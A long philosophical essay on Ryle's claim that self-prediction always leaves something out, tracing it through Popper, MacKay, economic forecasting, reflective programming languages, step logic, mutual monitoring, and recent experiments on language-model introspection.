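Ryle thought that people always leave something out when they predict their own acts, and that this explains a common feeling about free will. If he is right, no later act can supply what is missing in time. A diarist can add to Monday's entry on Tuesday, but by then it is too late to correct a forecast of what she would do on Monday.

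The feeling arises when people try to think of their own lives as running like clocks or rivers. A man finds it absurd that his next act is already fixed and that somebody could predict it. But he doesn't find it absurd that another person's next act is fixed, or that somebody could have predicted what he himself did yesterday. He has the feeling only when he tries to predict his own next act, which Ryle compares to a swimmer trying to overtake the waves he sends ahead of himself.

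### What the forecaster leaves out

Suppose a man wonders whether he will lose his temper at this afternoon's meeting. He considers how he behaved at earlier meetings, how badly he slept and how much he dislikes the chairman. According to Ryle, he can't also consider the forecasting he is doing now, because a prediction is a higher-order act and no such act can be about itself. But the forecasting may make him calmer or angrier, so he has left out at least one fact that bears on what he will do.

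Ryle concludes that although people are seldom surprised by what they do, their expectations are likely to be wrong when they try hardest to predict it. This doesn't quite follow, because his premise is only that forecasting *may* make a difference to the act, and a forecast can leave out a fact and still be right. A man who predicts that he will catch the 8.15 train, as he does every morning, will probably catch it however long he thinks about it.

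Ryle adds that his argument does not rule out other people predicting the man. His wife may know that he will lose his temper, and that brooding always makes him worse. He may also explain his outburst himself once he has calmed down. So the outburst and the brooding may both have ordinary causes, and the argument gives no reason to think that anyone's acts are uncaused.

A missing fact also seems unlikely to explain the feeling of freedom. A man who can't tell whether his cold will get worse doesn't feel free to decide the matter. Ignorance may explain why he can't say what he will do this afternoon, but not why the choice seems to be up to him.

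### Popper's machines

Karl Popper drew a much larger conclusion from the limits of self-prediction in his article *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950). Most physicists thought that only quantum physics left some events undetermined, but Popper argued that Newton's physics has a similar gap, because no calculating machine that is part of the physical world can fully predict itself. Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that Popper saw two obstacles to self-prediction, one physical and one logical.

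The physical obstacle to self-prediction is similar to the problem of self-measurement. To forecast its exact state at noon, a machine needs an exact record of its current state, but storing that record changes the state.

Popper based the logical obstacle on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that no consistent system of rules for proving statements of arithmetic can prove all the true ones. A rough analogy is a machine that must answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer be no?" Either answer is wrong, so the machine can't correctly predict what it will say. But its wiring still determines its answer, and an engineer with the wiring diagram may be able to work out that it will print "yes".

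According to Takács, Popper thought the impossibility of self-prediction suggested that the universe as a whole is indeterministic. Ryle refuses to make this inference. Popper was arguing against "scientific determinism", the doctrine that someone inside the world could in principle calculate any event in advance, as precisely as they liked. If the doctrine covers the calculator's own future, the impossibility of self-prediction refutes it. But an event that nobody inside the world can calculate may still have causes that make it inevitable.

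Popper had another argument, which does not depend on self-prediction. According to the London Review of Books' review of *The Open Universe*, a tiny difference in starting conditions can produce an enormous difference later, so nobody can say how accurately they must measure the present to forecast the future. This problem affects forecasts of anything, including the weather, whereas Ryle's affects only forecasts of oneself.

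### MacKay's chooser

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, accepted in *Man as a Mechanism* (1959) that scientists can study the brain in the same sort of way as the heart or the kidneys. A year later, in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, he argued that people would still be free in an important sense even if their brains were completely mechanical.

Suppose a scientist knows the entire state of a woman's brain and calculates that she will choose tea. MacKay assumed that any change in what a person believes involves a change in their brain. If the woman came to believe the forecast, her brain would no longer be in the state the scientist used in the calculation, so the calculation would not show that she was right to believe it. The scientist could look instead for a forecast that would be correct if she believed it. But then its truth might depend on her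 believing it, and she would not necessarily be wrong to reject it.

An eclipse forecast is different because anyone who accepts the astronomer's theory and data has to accept the predicted date, and the eclipse will happen then whether or not they believe it. MacKay held that before the woman chooses, there is no forecast of her choice that she has to accept in this way.

MacKay's argument goes further than Ryle's. Ryle's difficulty is about a forecast that the woman makes herself, while MacKay's applies even to one that a scientist makes and locks in a drawer. MacKay also thought he had found a real kind of freedom, whereas Ryle was only explaining why people find it hard to imagine their own futures as fixed. But the forecast in the drawer may be correct, and it may be certain that the woman will choose tea even though she need not believe the forecast.

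### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Economists had long worried about forecasts that change what people do. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that make it false. *Performative Prediction* (2023) mentions traffic forecasts as an everyday example. Drivers who hear that a road will be jammed may avoid it and so prevent the jam.

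Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a forecaster can take this effect into account. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts that year. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out their reasoning with a response function R, where R(p) is what happens if the forecaster announces p. The forecast is correct when R(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point, and there must be at least one if R is continuous and stays within fixed bounds.

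The same reasoning applies to one person. Suppose a woman forecasts how long she will take to write a letter, and the longer she expects to take, the faster she works. If she forecasts p minutes, she takes 60 − 0.5p minutes. A forecast of 60 leads her to finish in 30, and a forecast of 20 leads her to take 50. For a correct forecast we need

p = 60 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 60 and p = 40.

If she forecasts 40 minutes, she takes 40 minutes. The forecast affects how long she takes, but she has already allowed for that.

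She can solve the equation in one step and get 40. Ryle's example of the swimmer suggests that she would have to keep revising her forecast instead. If she started with 60, she would realise that this would lead to 30. If she then changed her forecast to 30, that would lead to 45, and so on through 37.5 and 41.25 without ever quite reaching 40.

Without the equation, she might never find the correct forecast. If a forecast of p minutes led her to take 100 − 1.5p minutes instead, 40 would still be correct. But if she started with 44 and kept replacing her forecast with the time it would lead to, she would get 34, then 49, then 26.5, moving further from 40 each time.

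The result doesn't depend on a formula as simple as these. Suppose that for any forecast from 0 to 60 minutes, she takes between 0 and 60 minutes, and that the time she takes never jumps as the forecast changes gradually. A forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 60 can't be too low, so some forecast in that range must be exactly right.

This shows only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public forecast unless the forecast rests on a very narrow class of data. The letter-writer's task is easier in one way, because she can learn how her expectations affect her by looking back on earlier letters. Ryle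 thought people learn most things about themselves by looking back like this.

### People who do the opposite

Suppose a man takes 15 minutes whenever he forecasts 30 minutes or more, and 45 minutes whenever he forecasts less than 30. No forecast he makes can be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani's result does not apply to him, because the time he takes jumps from 45 minutes to 15 when his forecast reaches 30.

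*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) traces such cases to three assumptions that cannot all be true: that one process always predicts every process correctly, that another always does something other than what the predictions it receives say it will do, and that the second gets its predictions from the first. Since contrary people and machines are easy to imagine, and even to build, no method of prediction can be right about everyone who consults it.

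Forecasts of chances can do a little better. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who may choose partly at random can make forecasts that match the outcomes on average, even if a small change in the forecast abruptly changes how people respond. Suppose a contrary man has tea if he hears that the chance of his having tea is below 50 per cent, and coffee otherwise. Each morning the forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to tell him 49 or 51 per cent. He will have tea on about half the mornings, and the average forecast will also be about half. But all anyone can learn from the forecast about today's drink is that he will choose the one to which it gives the lower chance. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass demanding tests of this kind and explain none of the variation in what people do.

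### When the effort of forecasting matters

The letter-writer's equation included the effect of her answer, but Ryle also worried about the effect of working it out. Suppose each minute she spends forecasting tires her enough to add a minute to the writing time. If she spends m minutes forecasting, she takes 60 + m − 0.5p minutes to write the letter, so the correct forecast is p = 40 + 2m/3. If she knows she will spend three minutes forecasting, she can correctly forecast 42 minutes.

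In making her prediction, the woman takes into account the fact that she is making it, which Ryle said was impossible. She knows from experience how forecasting usually affects her, and she applies this to the forecast she is making now.

But she can't check that it is having its usual effect. Perhaps thinking about the letter has reminded her of an old quarrel, which will slow her down by ten minutes. If she notices this, she can revise her forecast, but the revision may upset her further. At some point she has to stop forecasting and write the letter, and she can only assume what effect the last part of her forecasting will have.

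This much of Ryle's argument holds, because no act can check itself. She therefore can't be certain of her forecast, but that doesn't make it likely to be wrong. If the last part of her forecasting makes a difference of only a minute or two, she can forecast "between 35 and 50 minutes" and be right nearly every time.

Ryle adds that the one thing he can't prepare himself for is the next thought he is going to think. That is true of a new idea, since anyone who predicts it in detail has already had it. But a woman can decide to go through the seven times table in her head and do so without surprise.

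### Deciding as a kind of prediction

Deciding and predicting seem to be different. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, compares a player who predicts that he will lose a match with one who decides to throw it. Both expect to lose, but only the second has made up his mind to lose.

The American philosopher David Velleman argued in *Epistemic Freedom* (1989) that a decision is nevertheless a kind of prediction. Holton's *Free Will XV* summarises his view as the claim that an intention is a belief that makes itself true. The person believes that she will do something as a result of having that very belief. In the letter example's terms, R(p) = p for every option open to her, so she will be right whichever one she predicts.

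*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (2016) gives the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. Even if she has stayed up every night this month, she will do whichever of the two she concludes she will do. Velleman calls her future epistemically open because she doesn't have to describe it in one particular way to be right.

This explains why the future seems to be up to Tamsin, which Ryle's missing fact did not. Ryle treats a forecast's effect on the act as a source of error, whereas Velleman thinks this effect makes the forecast come true. Like Ryle, Velleman doesn't claim that Tamsin is free of causes. Her brother may know her well enough to have predicted an hour ago that she would decide to read.

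The remark "I am now speaking" is true as soon as someone says it, but a decision still has to be carried out. Tamsin may decide to finish the chapter and then fall asleep on the second page.

Velleman's account of intention is open to doubt. A footballer may miss a penalty because believing he will miss makes him nervous, though he never decided to miss. Velleman could reply that a person who intends something holds the belief because she wants it to come true. But people also decide to give up smoking while expecting to fail. Holton asks whether Velleman's claim could be put differently. Perhaps it could. If Tamsin usually does what she decides, she can find out what she will do by deciding, whether or not her decision is itself a belief.

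### Predicting oneself and doing the opposite

Philosophers call the problem of the contrary person the paradox of predictability. Takács illustrates it with a superintelligent machine, SIP9000, that knows every law of nature and has unlimited computing power. At noon either a blue or a red bulb will light. SIP9000 must press a button by 11:59 if it predicts blue, or leave it alone if it predicts red. A simple circuit called the Negator then lights the bulb that SIP9000 did not predict.

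SIP9000 may be able to predict exactly what will happen but unable to use this button to give the correct answer. If it is going to press the button, it can work out that the red bulb will light, but pressing the button is supposed to mean blue. Takács explains that Rummens and Cuypers took a similar view in 2010, arguing that the paradox requires a predictor inside the same world, a system that learns of the forecast, and a tendency in that system to do the opposite. If the predictor could keep its forecast secret, it could be right.

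Takács objects that they did not seriously consider a predictor that predicts itself. Such a predictor can't hide its forecast from the system that might act against it, because the two are the same system. Like Victor Gijsbers in a 2023 paper, Takács traces the paradox to Alan Turing's proof that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop, and concludes that no physical agent can predict itself.

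That conclusion is too strong if it means every such forecast must fail, because the woman who forecast 40 minutes was right. The paradox shows only that no method of self-prediction works for everyone who might use it, and most people don't do the opposite of whatever they predict, as a Negator would.

Suppose a man always did the opposite of what he expected himself to do. If Velleman is right that a decision is a self-fulfilling prediction, this man could never decide to stay up reading or to go to bed, because concluding that he would do one would make him do the other. His wife could still predict what he would do, as long as she knew what he expected and didn't tell him her prediction.

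## Do programs built to inspect themselves have the same structure?

Ryle's argument is hard to test on people because nobody can list everything a person has done, or say which acts were about which other acts. Programs are easier to test because their designers wrote down every step. A quine prints its own text but doesn't examine what it is doing. In the 1980s, several researchers designed systems that do examine their own workings as they run, and their designs show what each inspection covers and leaves out.

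### One step up in 3-Lisp

In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Smith (1982) described 3-Lisp, a version of the programming language Lisp. An interpreter is a program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out. Ordinarily a program can't inspect its interpreter, so it can't determine how long the interpreter has been working on a problem or why the interpreter started a particular procedure.

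Smith wanted a language in which programs could inspect themselves and act on what they found. He gives the example of falling out of a canoe. Working out that he should have leaned downstream helps a canoeist only if he leans that way next time. He also can't work it out if he has forgotten what he was doing just before he capsized. A program likewise needs an accurate description of what it was doing, and changing the description has to change what it does next.

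In 3-Lisp this description has three main parts: the expression that the interpreter has reached; the environment, which records what each name stands for; and the continuation, which specifies what to do with the result. For example, a program might have to work out (2 + x) × 5, where x is 3. When the interpreter reaches x, the expression is "x", the environment records that x is 3, and the continuation is "add the result to 2, then multiply by 5". An ordinary program depends on all three parts but has no way to refer to them.

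A 3-Lisp programmer can access them by writing what Smith calls a reflective procedure. Suppose she names it *peek* and changes the sum to (2 + *peek* x) × 5. When the interpreter reaches *peek*, it runs the procedure one level up, where the interpreter itself runs, and gives it the expression, environment and continuation. *Peek* can copy them into a log and then pass 3 to the continuation, which gives 25 as before. It can also pass 4 instead, which gives 30, or ignore the continuation, so that the multiplication never happens.

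But *peek* is a program too. While it runs, it has its own expression, environment and continuation, which it depends on and can't inspect. To make them available, *peek* would have to call another reflective procedure, which would run one level higher.

| Level | What is running | What it can inspect | What it depends on but can't inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program | The numbers in the sum | The program's expression, environment and continuation |
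| 1 | *Peek* | The program's expression, environment and continuation | *Peek*'s expression, environment and continuation |
| 2 | A reflective procedure that *peek* calls | *Peek*'s expression, environment and continuation | Its own expression, environment and continuation |

Smith describes this in terms close to Ryle's. When a process reflects, it considers its state "just a moment earlier", and meanwhile "a new background fills in". He says no program can think about the fact that it is, at that instant, thinking about itself.

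This agreement is weaker evidence for Ryle than it may seem, because Smith chose to build the language this way. He says that his system of levels excludes self-referring expressions "practically if not formally", partly to avoid the paradoxes they cause. But 3-Lisp shows that the structure doesn't depend on human failings. *Peek* doesn't inspect itself, even though the program waits while *peek* runs and *peek* receives an exact record. Nothing has faded from memory, and the inspection doesn't disturb what it inspects, whereas naming one's anger disturbs the anger.

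### An endless tower on a finite machine

A programmer may want to inspect any level, so each interpreter needs another to run it. Smith therefore defines 3-Lisp as an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one below. Like an infinite row of Armstrong's scanners, this tower seems to leave no part uninspected.

The tower can run on a finite machine because, above a certain level, each interpreter would only be running another copy of itself. The machine can skip those levels because its designers already know what the result would be. Des Rivières (1983), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, calls a level boring if it processes only the interpreter's own standard code. In the original example, level 1 has to process the sum, and every level from 2 upwards is boring. Once the programmer adds *peek*, level 2 has to process it, so the boring levels start at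 3. If *peek* calls a reflective procedure of its own, they start at 4.

The machine begins by running the program directly, as though every level from 2 upwards were boring. If it then reaches *peek*, it can restart the calculation with an interpreter between itself and the program. A quicker way is to work out what state that interpreter would be in if it had been running all along, and continue from there. Either way, the machine adds a level only when the program needs one.

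Removing a level afterwards is harder. Des Rivières warns that a programmer's code may have left a "time bomb" at a higher level, which will go off some time after the level has become boring. The machine can ignore such a level only if it can return there in time.

A program could keep calling reflective procedures at higher and higher levels for ever, but it would never finish, and des Rivières thinks it reasonable not to require such a program to finish. By any given moment, a machine has run the programmer's code at only finitely many levels, and nothing has inspected the code running at the highest one. The finiteness premise is therefore true of anything a machine has actually done with the tower, although it is false of the tower as Smith defines it.

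3-Lisp also leaves out more than Ryle's argument requires. The interpreter's account of itself doesn't cover error handling, input and output, or garbage collection. The same things would be missing at every level, however many levels a program climbed.

Wand and Friedman took up the idea of the tower in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, where they set out to describe it without relying on reflection. The *3-LISP* entry in HOPL, an online history of programming languages, lists Brown and Blond among the languages that evolved from 3-LISP and says that 3-LISP also influenced CLOS, Common Lisp's object system. According to the web page *3-lisp*, which offers the original code, programmers now usually call Smith's "reflection" "reification".

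Many ordinary programming languages, including Java, now have a limited form of reflection. Valitutti and Trautteur (2017), in *Providing Self-Aware Systems with Reflexivity*, point out that reflection takes up only a small part of a program's run, and they modified a Lisp interpreter to make inspection happen at every step. After executing an instruction, their interpreter retrieves the instruction's code and executes it again in a second process, which can also examine the whole program's code.

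Valitutti and Trautteur wanted to avoid the paradox of an observer that is identical to what it observes, so they settled for two processes that run side by side, with each step of the second coming after the matching step of the first. The second process observes every step of the first, just as Ryle's singing-master could parody every word his pupil sang, but no third process observes the steps of the second.

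### A reasoner that is one step behind

A 3-Lisp program inspects itself only where a programmer has told it to. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, described a reasoner that inspects itself at every step. Logicians usually ask what follows from a set of beliefs, however long it would take to work out. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis were interested in reasoners for whom time matters, such as Dudley, who has to save Nell from an oncoming train and has less time to act the longer he plans.

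In a step logic, the reasoner has a list of sentences, and at each tick of a clock it makes a new list by applying fixed rules to the old one. Saying that it knows a sentence at a given step means only that the sentence is on that step's list.

One of the rules produces reports of ignorance. If a sentence occurs inside another sentence on the list at step t but isn't on the list itself, the rule adds a statement to the list at step t + 1 that the reasoner did not know that sentence at step t. The rule covers only sentences that already occur inside others because the reasoner couldn't list the infinitely many sentences it doesn't know.

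Their main example comes from the computer scientist Robert Moore. A man who has never heard of having a brother concludes that he hasn't got one, since he would know if he had. At step 1, the reasoner's list contains two relevant sentences:

- If my parents have two sons, I have a brother.
- If I did not know a moment ago that I had a brother, I have no brother.

The table shows what happens next, without the reports that make no difference here.

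| Step | New conclusion about brothers | New report about its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | None | At step 1, I did not know that I had a brother. |
| 3 | I have no brother. | At step 2, I did not know that I had no brother. |

The report at step 3 is true but out of date, because by then the reasoner knows that it has no brother. It could report that knowledge at step 4 at the earliest, and only with a rule for reporting what it knows, which this version lacks.

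The delay can cause mistakes. Suppose the list at step 1 also includes the fact that the reasoner's parents have two sons. At step 2 the reasoner concludes that it has a brother, and also reports that it did not know this at step 1. The report is true, but at step 3 the reasoner uses it to conclude that it has no brother, so the list now contains a contradiction.

In ordinary logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction. In this system, the reasoner notes the contradiction at step 4 and doesn't carry either sentence forward to step 5. But at step 5 it again concludes that it has a brother, because its parents still have two sons. It can't again conclude that it has no brother, because that would require a more recent report of ignorance, and by step 3 it was no longer ignorant.

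Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis explain why they let the reasoner report its ignorance only after a delay. If it had to add the reports about a list to that same list, each addition would change what it was reporting on, because the reasoner would then know something new, namely the report itself.

This doesn't rule out every report of that kind. A list could correctly contain the sentence "This list does not say that I have a brother", just as the tourist was right that she was speaking English. But to find out what is missing from a list, the reasoner has to go through the finished list, and by then the reasoner is making the next one. Step logic therefore fits the repaired version of Ryle's argument, which is about checks, better than the original.

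Perlis and his colleagues later extended step logics and renamed them active logics. *Active Logics*, by Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues, presents them as a unified approach. Another paper from the project, *Stop the World! I Want to Think!*, argues that it is a mistake to treat planning as separate from action. Ryle's argument similarly depends on treating a review as one more act, since only then can the review itself go unreviewed.

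### Watching another part of the same system

A designer can avoid the problem of a part watching itself by having another part watch it. In *B-Brains*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), the American computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagines dividing a brain into two parts. The A-brain senses and acts on the outside world, while the B-brain senses and acts on only the A-brain.

If A keeps repeating itself, B can make it stop, and if A gets lost in detail, B can make it take a broader view. B need not understand what A is doing, just as a management consultant can tell that a firm is repeating the same steps without progress even without knowing its trade. B may also interfere when it shouldn't. Adding a long column of numbers looks repetitive, so B might keep interrupting A. Minsky suggests that a person in this state would complain of being bored.

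Nothing in this arrangement watches the B-brain. Minsky says that a C-brain could watch it, another brain could watch the C-brain, and so on. This gives a series like Armstrong's scanners, and nothing watches the last brain in it.

Minsky also thought that self-observation was always late. In the book's *Glossary and Bibliography* he writes that human consciousness can represent only "a little of the recent past", never the present moment, because each part of the mind can record only so much of recent events and the parts take time to communicate. He adds that people distort their short-term memories by examining them. These are claims about how brains work, and a machine could have more storage, faster connections and records that inspection doesn't distort. Inspecting 3-Lisp's records doesn't distort them, so if *peek* leaves itself out, it must do so for some other reason.

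Programmers meet the problem in everyday work. The Linux operating system has a tool called ftrace, which can log the functions that run in the kernel, the core of the system. A function is a named piece of a program that other pieces can call. Each time a function starts, ftrace writes a line in the log, but it has to call functions itself to do so.

If the tracer also logged the functions it uses to write its log, it would have to write a line about the first of them before it could finish the line it was on. Writing that line would mean calling a function again, which would need its own line, and so on, so the tracer would never finish a line. Programmers therefore mark certain functions for the tracer to skip, including ones it uses itself, and add a guard that stops it from starting again in the middle of its own work.

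Without these precautions, the tracer would never finish a log entry, because it would have to log each of its own functions before that function could do anything. The singing-master who parodies himself can finish each parody because he sings it after the note it mocks. With the precautions, the log can cover the rest of the kernel but not the tracer's own work, so an engineer has to use another tool to see what the tracer is doing.

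Powell (2019), in *Artificial Consciousness and Security*, describes a similar limit on debuggers, which programmers use to examine other programs as they run. A debugger can't read the current values in the registers (small stores in the processor) that it is using to do the reading, but it can save earlier values and check them later. Powell also suggests having one process monitor another, but says the second can't monitor the first because this would amount to self-monitoring.

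### Every component, but not every event

Powell may be right if monitoring a process means tracking everything it does. But two programs can easily check whether each other is working. Suppose program B checks program A at every odd second, A checks B at every even second, and each check tests whether the other program carried out its last check properly. Each program then has a monitor, and neither has to monitor itself. If A breaks down, B will detect the failure within three seconds.

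If we count checks instead of programs, there have been eight by the end of second 8. A made the eighth by examining B's check from second 7, but neither program has examined this eighth check yet. B will do that at second 9, so the programs are taking turns at the singing-master's task.

The claim that a system monitors itself completely is ambiguous. It may mean that every component has a monitor, which two programs can achieve by monitoring each other. Or it may mean that the system has checked every event so far, including every check, which the repaired version of Ryle's argument rules out for any finite number of checks. Ryle's argument is about events, so it does not rule out a system in which every component has a monitor.

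Components can monitor each other in a loop because they persist over time. B can check A repeatedly, but each check happens only once, and the checks form a sequence from earlier to later. A component can also monitor itself in this sense, as when a program reads its own log from the day before.

Des Rivières notes that a 3-Lisp program can look up the code of the interpreter's main procedures and confirm that it matches its description. That same code is running the program during the inspection. But the program can't inspect the state that code has reached without going up a level, and the level above then has a state that it can't inspect.

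Engineers mostly care about components, because a faulty part is likely to keep failing until someone notices. But sometimes a single event matters more. If A wrongly concludes at second 8 that B is dangerous and cuts the power to the building, B's check of that decision, due at second 9, would be too late to help. And if both programs fail in the same second, neither will report it, although each had a monitor.

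Mutual monitoring is harder if the programs can interfere with each other. Minsky warned that if the A-brain and the B-brain watched each other too closely, "the entire system might become unstable". He doesn't say how, but this could happen if each program stops the other whenever the other seems to be repeating itself. Checking is repetitive, so one of them will soon be stopped, leaving the other without a monitor.

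### Lucas's contrast between minds and machines

In "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961), the British philosopher J. R. Lucas mainly argued that a person can see the truth of a statement that Gödel's theorem shows a given consistent machine can't prove. He also argued from self-consciousness, claiming that a conscious being can consider its own performance while remaining the same being that performed, whereas a machine can't take its performance into account without becoming a different machine, the old one with a new part. Lucas thought a mind is already complete and needs no extra part.

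On Ryle's account, this contrast fails. Lucas is right that the man who dropped a plate doesn't grow a new part when he laughs at himself. But he does perform a new act, and his laugh is about the dropped plate, not about the laugh. He may have all the parts he needs, but he still hasn't considered the laugh.

Machines don't have to gain a part either. The step-logic reasoner applies the same rules at step 3 as at step 1, and only its list is new. When a 3-Lisp program goes up a level, the interpreter there is the same but in a different state. Lucas could count the new list or state as a new part, but then he would also have to count the new brain state that a man presumably has when he laughs at himself.

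Lucas would reply, correctly, that a consistent machine with fixed rules can never prove its own Gödel statement, however often it inspects itself. If a programmer adds the statement to its rules, the result is a different system with a Gödel statement of its own. But this limits what the machine can prove, not whether it can examine what it has done. Ryle's argument doesn't show whether people have the same limit, so it doesn't affect Lucas's main argument.

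Step logic is a stronger challenge to that argument. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, so Lucas had to consider whether people might be inconsistent machines. He answered that an inconsistent machine would leave its contradictions uncorrected and affirm anything, whereas people correct their contradictions when they notice them. The step-logic reasoner in the brother example contradicted itself at step 3, but it did not affirm everything, and it had dropped the mistake by step 5. That contradiction was easy to resolve, though, and Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis admit that their method doesn't yet handle harder ones.

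Lucas also said that a conscious being who knows something knows that he knows it, and knows that he knows that, and so on for as long as anyone keeps asking. He thought this regress was harmless because people would stop asking before the being ran out of answers. The machine des Rivières describes works in much the same way, producing another level of the tower whenever a program needs one.

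## Do language models that report on themselves have the same structure?

The designers of 3-Lisp and step logic decided what their programs could inspect. Engineers train a language model to predict the next piece of text, and nobody decides what it can inspect. It may write "I was too hasty just now" because something in its own activity led it to, or because people often write that. To tell which, we need to know what information about itself a model can access and whether it uses that information.

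### What a model can read

A model writes one token at a time, using one forward pass for each. In each pass, numbers that represent the text so far go up through a stack of layers, and the top layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token. A separate routine then picks one, often partly at random, and adds it to the text before the next pass begins.

Within a pass, each layer works on the output of the layers below it. It also stores some intermediate results, which it can use in every later pass. Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward through the text, but never down or back, and no layer takes its own output as input.

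The top layer's output is a special case because no later pass has access to it either. If the model gave "cat" a probability of 51 per cent and "dog" 49 per cent, the next pass receives only the word "cat" and whatever the layers stored while computing those probabilities.

Suppose someone asks a model to describe its own answer, and it replies "My answer has five words". For simplicity, let each word be one token.

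| Pass | Answer so far | Stored results it can use | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | From the question | My |
| 2 | My | From the question and pass 1 | answer |
| 3 | My answer | From the question and passes 1 and 2 | has |
| 4 | My answer has | From the question and passes 1 to 3 | five |
| 5 | My answer has five | From the question and passes 1 to 4 | words |
| 6 | My answer has five words | From the question and passes 1 to 5 | A token that ends the answer |

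When pass 4 produces "five", the answer has only three words, so "five" is a forecast. The later passes make it true by adding one more word and stopping. Within pass 4, a lower layer may compute a length and a higher layer may use it to choose the word, so one part of a pass can use the result of another. But nothing in pass 4 can take account of the choice of "five", because the routine makes that choice after the pass ends. Pass 6 is the first that can count all five words. If the count were wrong, the model could only add a correction, which would make the answer longer.

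Whether Ryle's structure holds depends on what we count as an act. If the act is the whole answer, it is about itself and true, so it is a counterexample to the non-identity premise, like the tourist's remark. If the act is a single pass, it can use the results of earlier passes but not the token it leads to. If the act is a single layer, it can use only results that already exist, so reading never forms a loop. Since the model has run only finitely many layers by any given moment, the same proof as before shows that there is always some result no layer has read. Reading a result isn't the same as checking it, but checking requires reading, so there is also always a result no layer has checked.

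Ryle held that any act can be commented on later. At the level of single passes, a model can't do this without outside help, because it can't read the top layer's numerical output from an earlier pass, however long it keeps writing. An engineer would have to record that output and type it into the conversation.

### A word the model did not choose

A model that can use its stored results may not do so. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) looked for evidence that versions of Claude do use them. Claude is made by the company Anthropic, where Lindsey works.

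He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then filled in the model's answer himself with a random word such as "bread". Engineers call such text a prefill. When he asked the model whether it had said "bread" on purpose or by accident, Claude Opus 4.1 typically replied that it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test with the model's earlier activity altered. He had recorded the model's activity as it was about to talk about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern that stands for bread. He added this pattern while the model read the sentence, before the prefilled word. The model disowned "bread" less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. He tried this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The effect depended on the pattern matching the word, and he found no similar effect when he added the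 pattern after the prefill, while the model read his question.

The text was the same each time, so the model can't have relied on the text alone. Lindsey suggests that it compared the word with stored results from before the word, including its predictions of what would come next. This resembles Ryle's retrospection, with the stored results as the log. It also shows how a log can mislead, because adding the pattern in effect forged an entry, and the model had no other record to check it against.

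*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a related test in which the experimenters replaced the stored results for the user's message with those from a different message. The model then reported a prefill in an answer it had written itself. With a suitable replacement, it also missed a real prefill. The model compared the stored results with the answer just before its verdict.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a question, asked at the end of a conversation, about whether anyone tampered with the model's earlier text. The model must answer "me" or "not me". The question doesn't cover that answer, which someone could also have prefilled. The experimenters would need to ask another question to find out.

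### Reporting a planted thought

Lindsey also told models that a researcher might plant a thought in them, and asked whether they noticed one. He added the pattern for one of 50 words while the model answered. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported a planted thought and named it correctly about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an added pattern, it never reported a planted thought. A success counted only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't have found out by reading its own answer.

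One of the failures is closer to Ryle's examples. The model denied noticing anything and began to say how normal its mental state felt, but the word "amphitheaters" appeared mid-sentence. It then remarked that this was odd and correctly reported "amphitheaters" as the planted thought. Lindsey doesn't count such cases as introspection because the model could rely on the words it had already produced. Ryle would not have objected to that, since a man who catches himself humming does so by hearing his own notes.

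The pattern was still present while the model answered, so this test doesn't show that models can look back. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted a concept while a model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the pattern before asking about it. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and examine, and measured the probability that it would answer yes.

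When the model was given only the question, planting a concept raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the question followed a document that explained how stored results work and stated that models can introspect, the probability rose from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. The researchers also read what the model would have answered at each of its 64 layers. The signal for "yes" was strongest around layer 60, and the last two or three layers weakened it. So a model may deny noticing anything even when its inner layers contain a trace of the planted concept.

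The result varies between models. With the same document and question, accuracy was 88.6 per cent on Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspect that models detect only that something is odd. They added trials in which they planted nothing but told the model it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had detected planted concepts with very few false alarms, but they reported planted thoughts in many of the new trials. When asked to choose between a planted thought, a manipulated prompt and neither, these two models and Gemma-3-27B could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Qwen2.5-72B hardly ever reported anything in these tests, but it did in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' tests when it was given a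 document to read first.

Singh and colleagues compare the question to reflection in programming languages, asking whether a model obtains descriptions of its own states or only uses those states. A model might report interference simply because some number had passed a threshold, much as a smoke alarm goes off without any record of what is burning. The report would often be right, but it wouldn't come from a description of the model's state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out.

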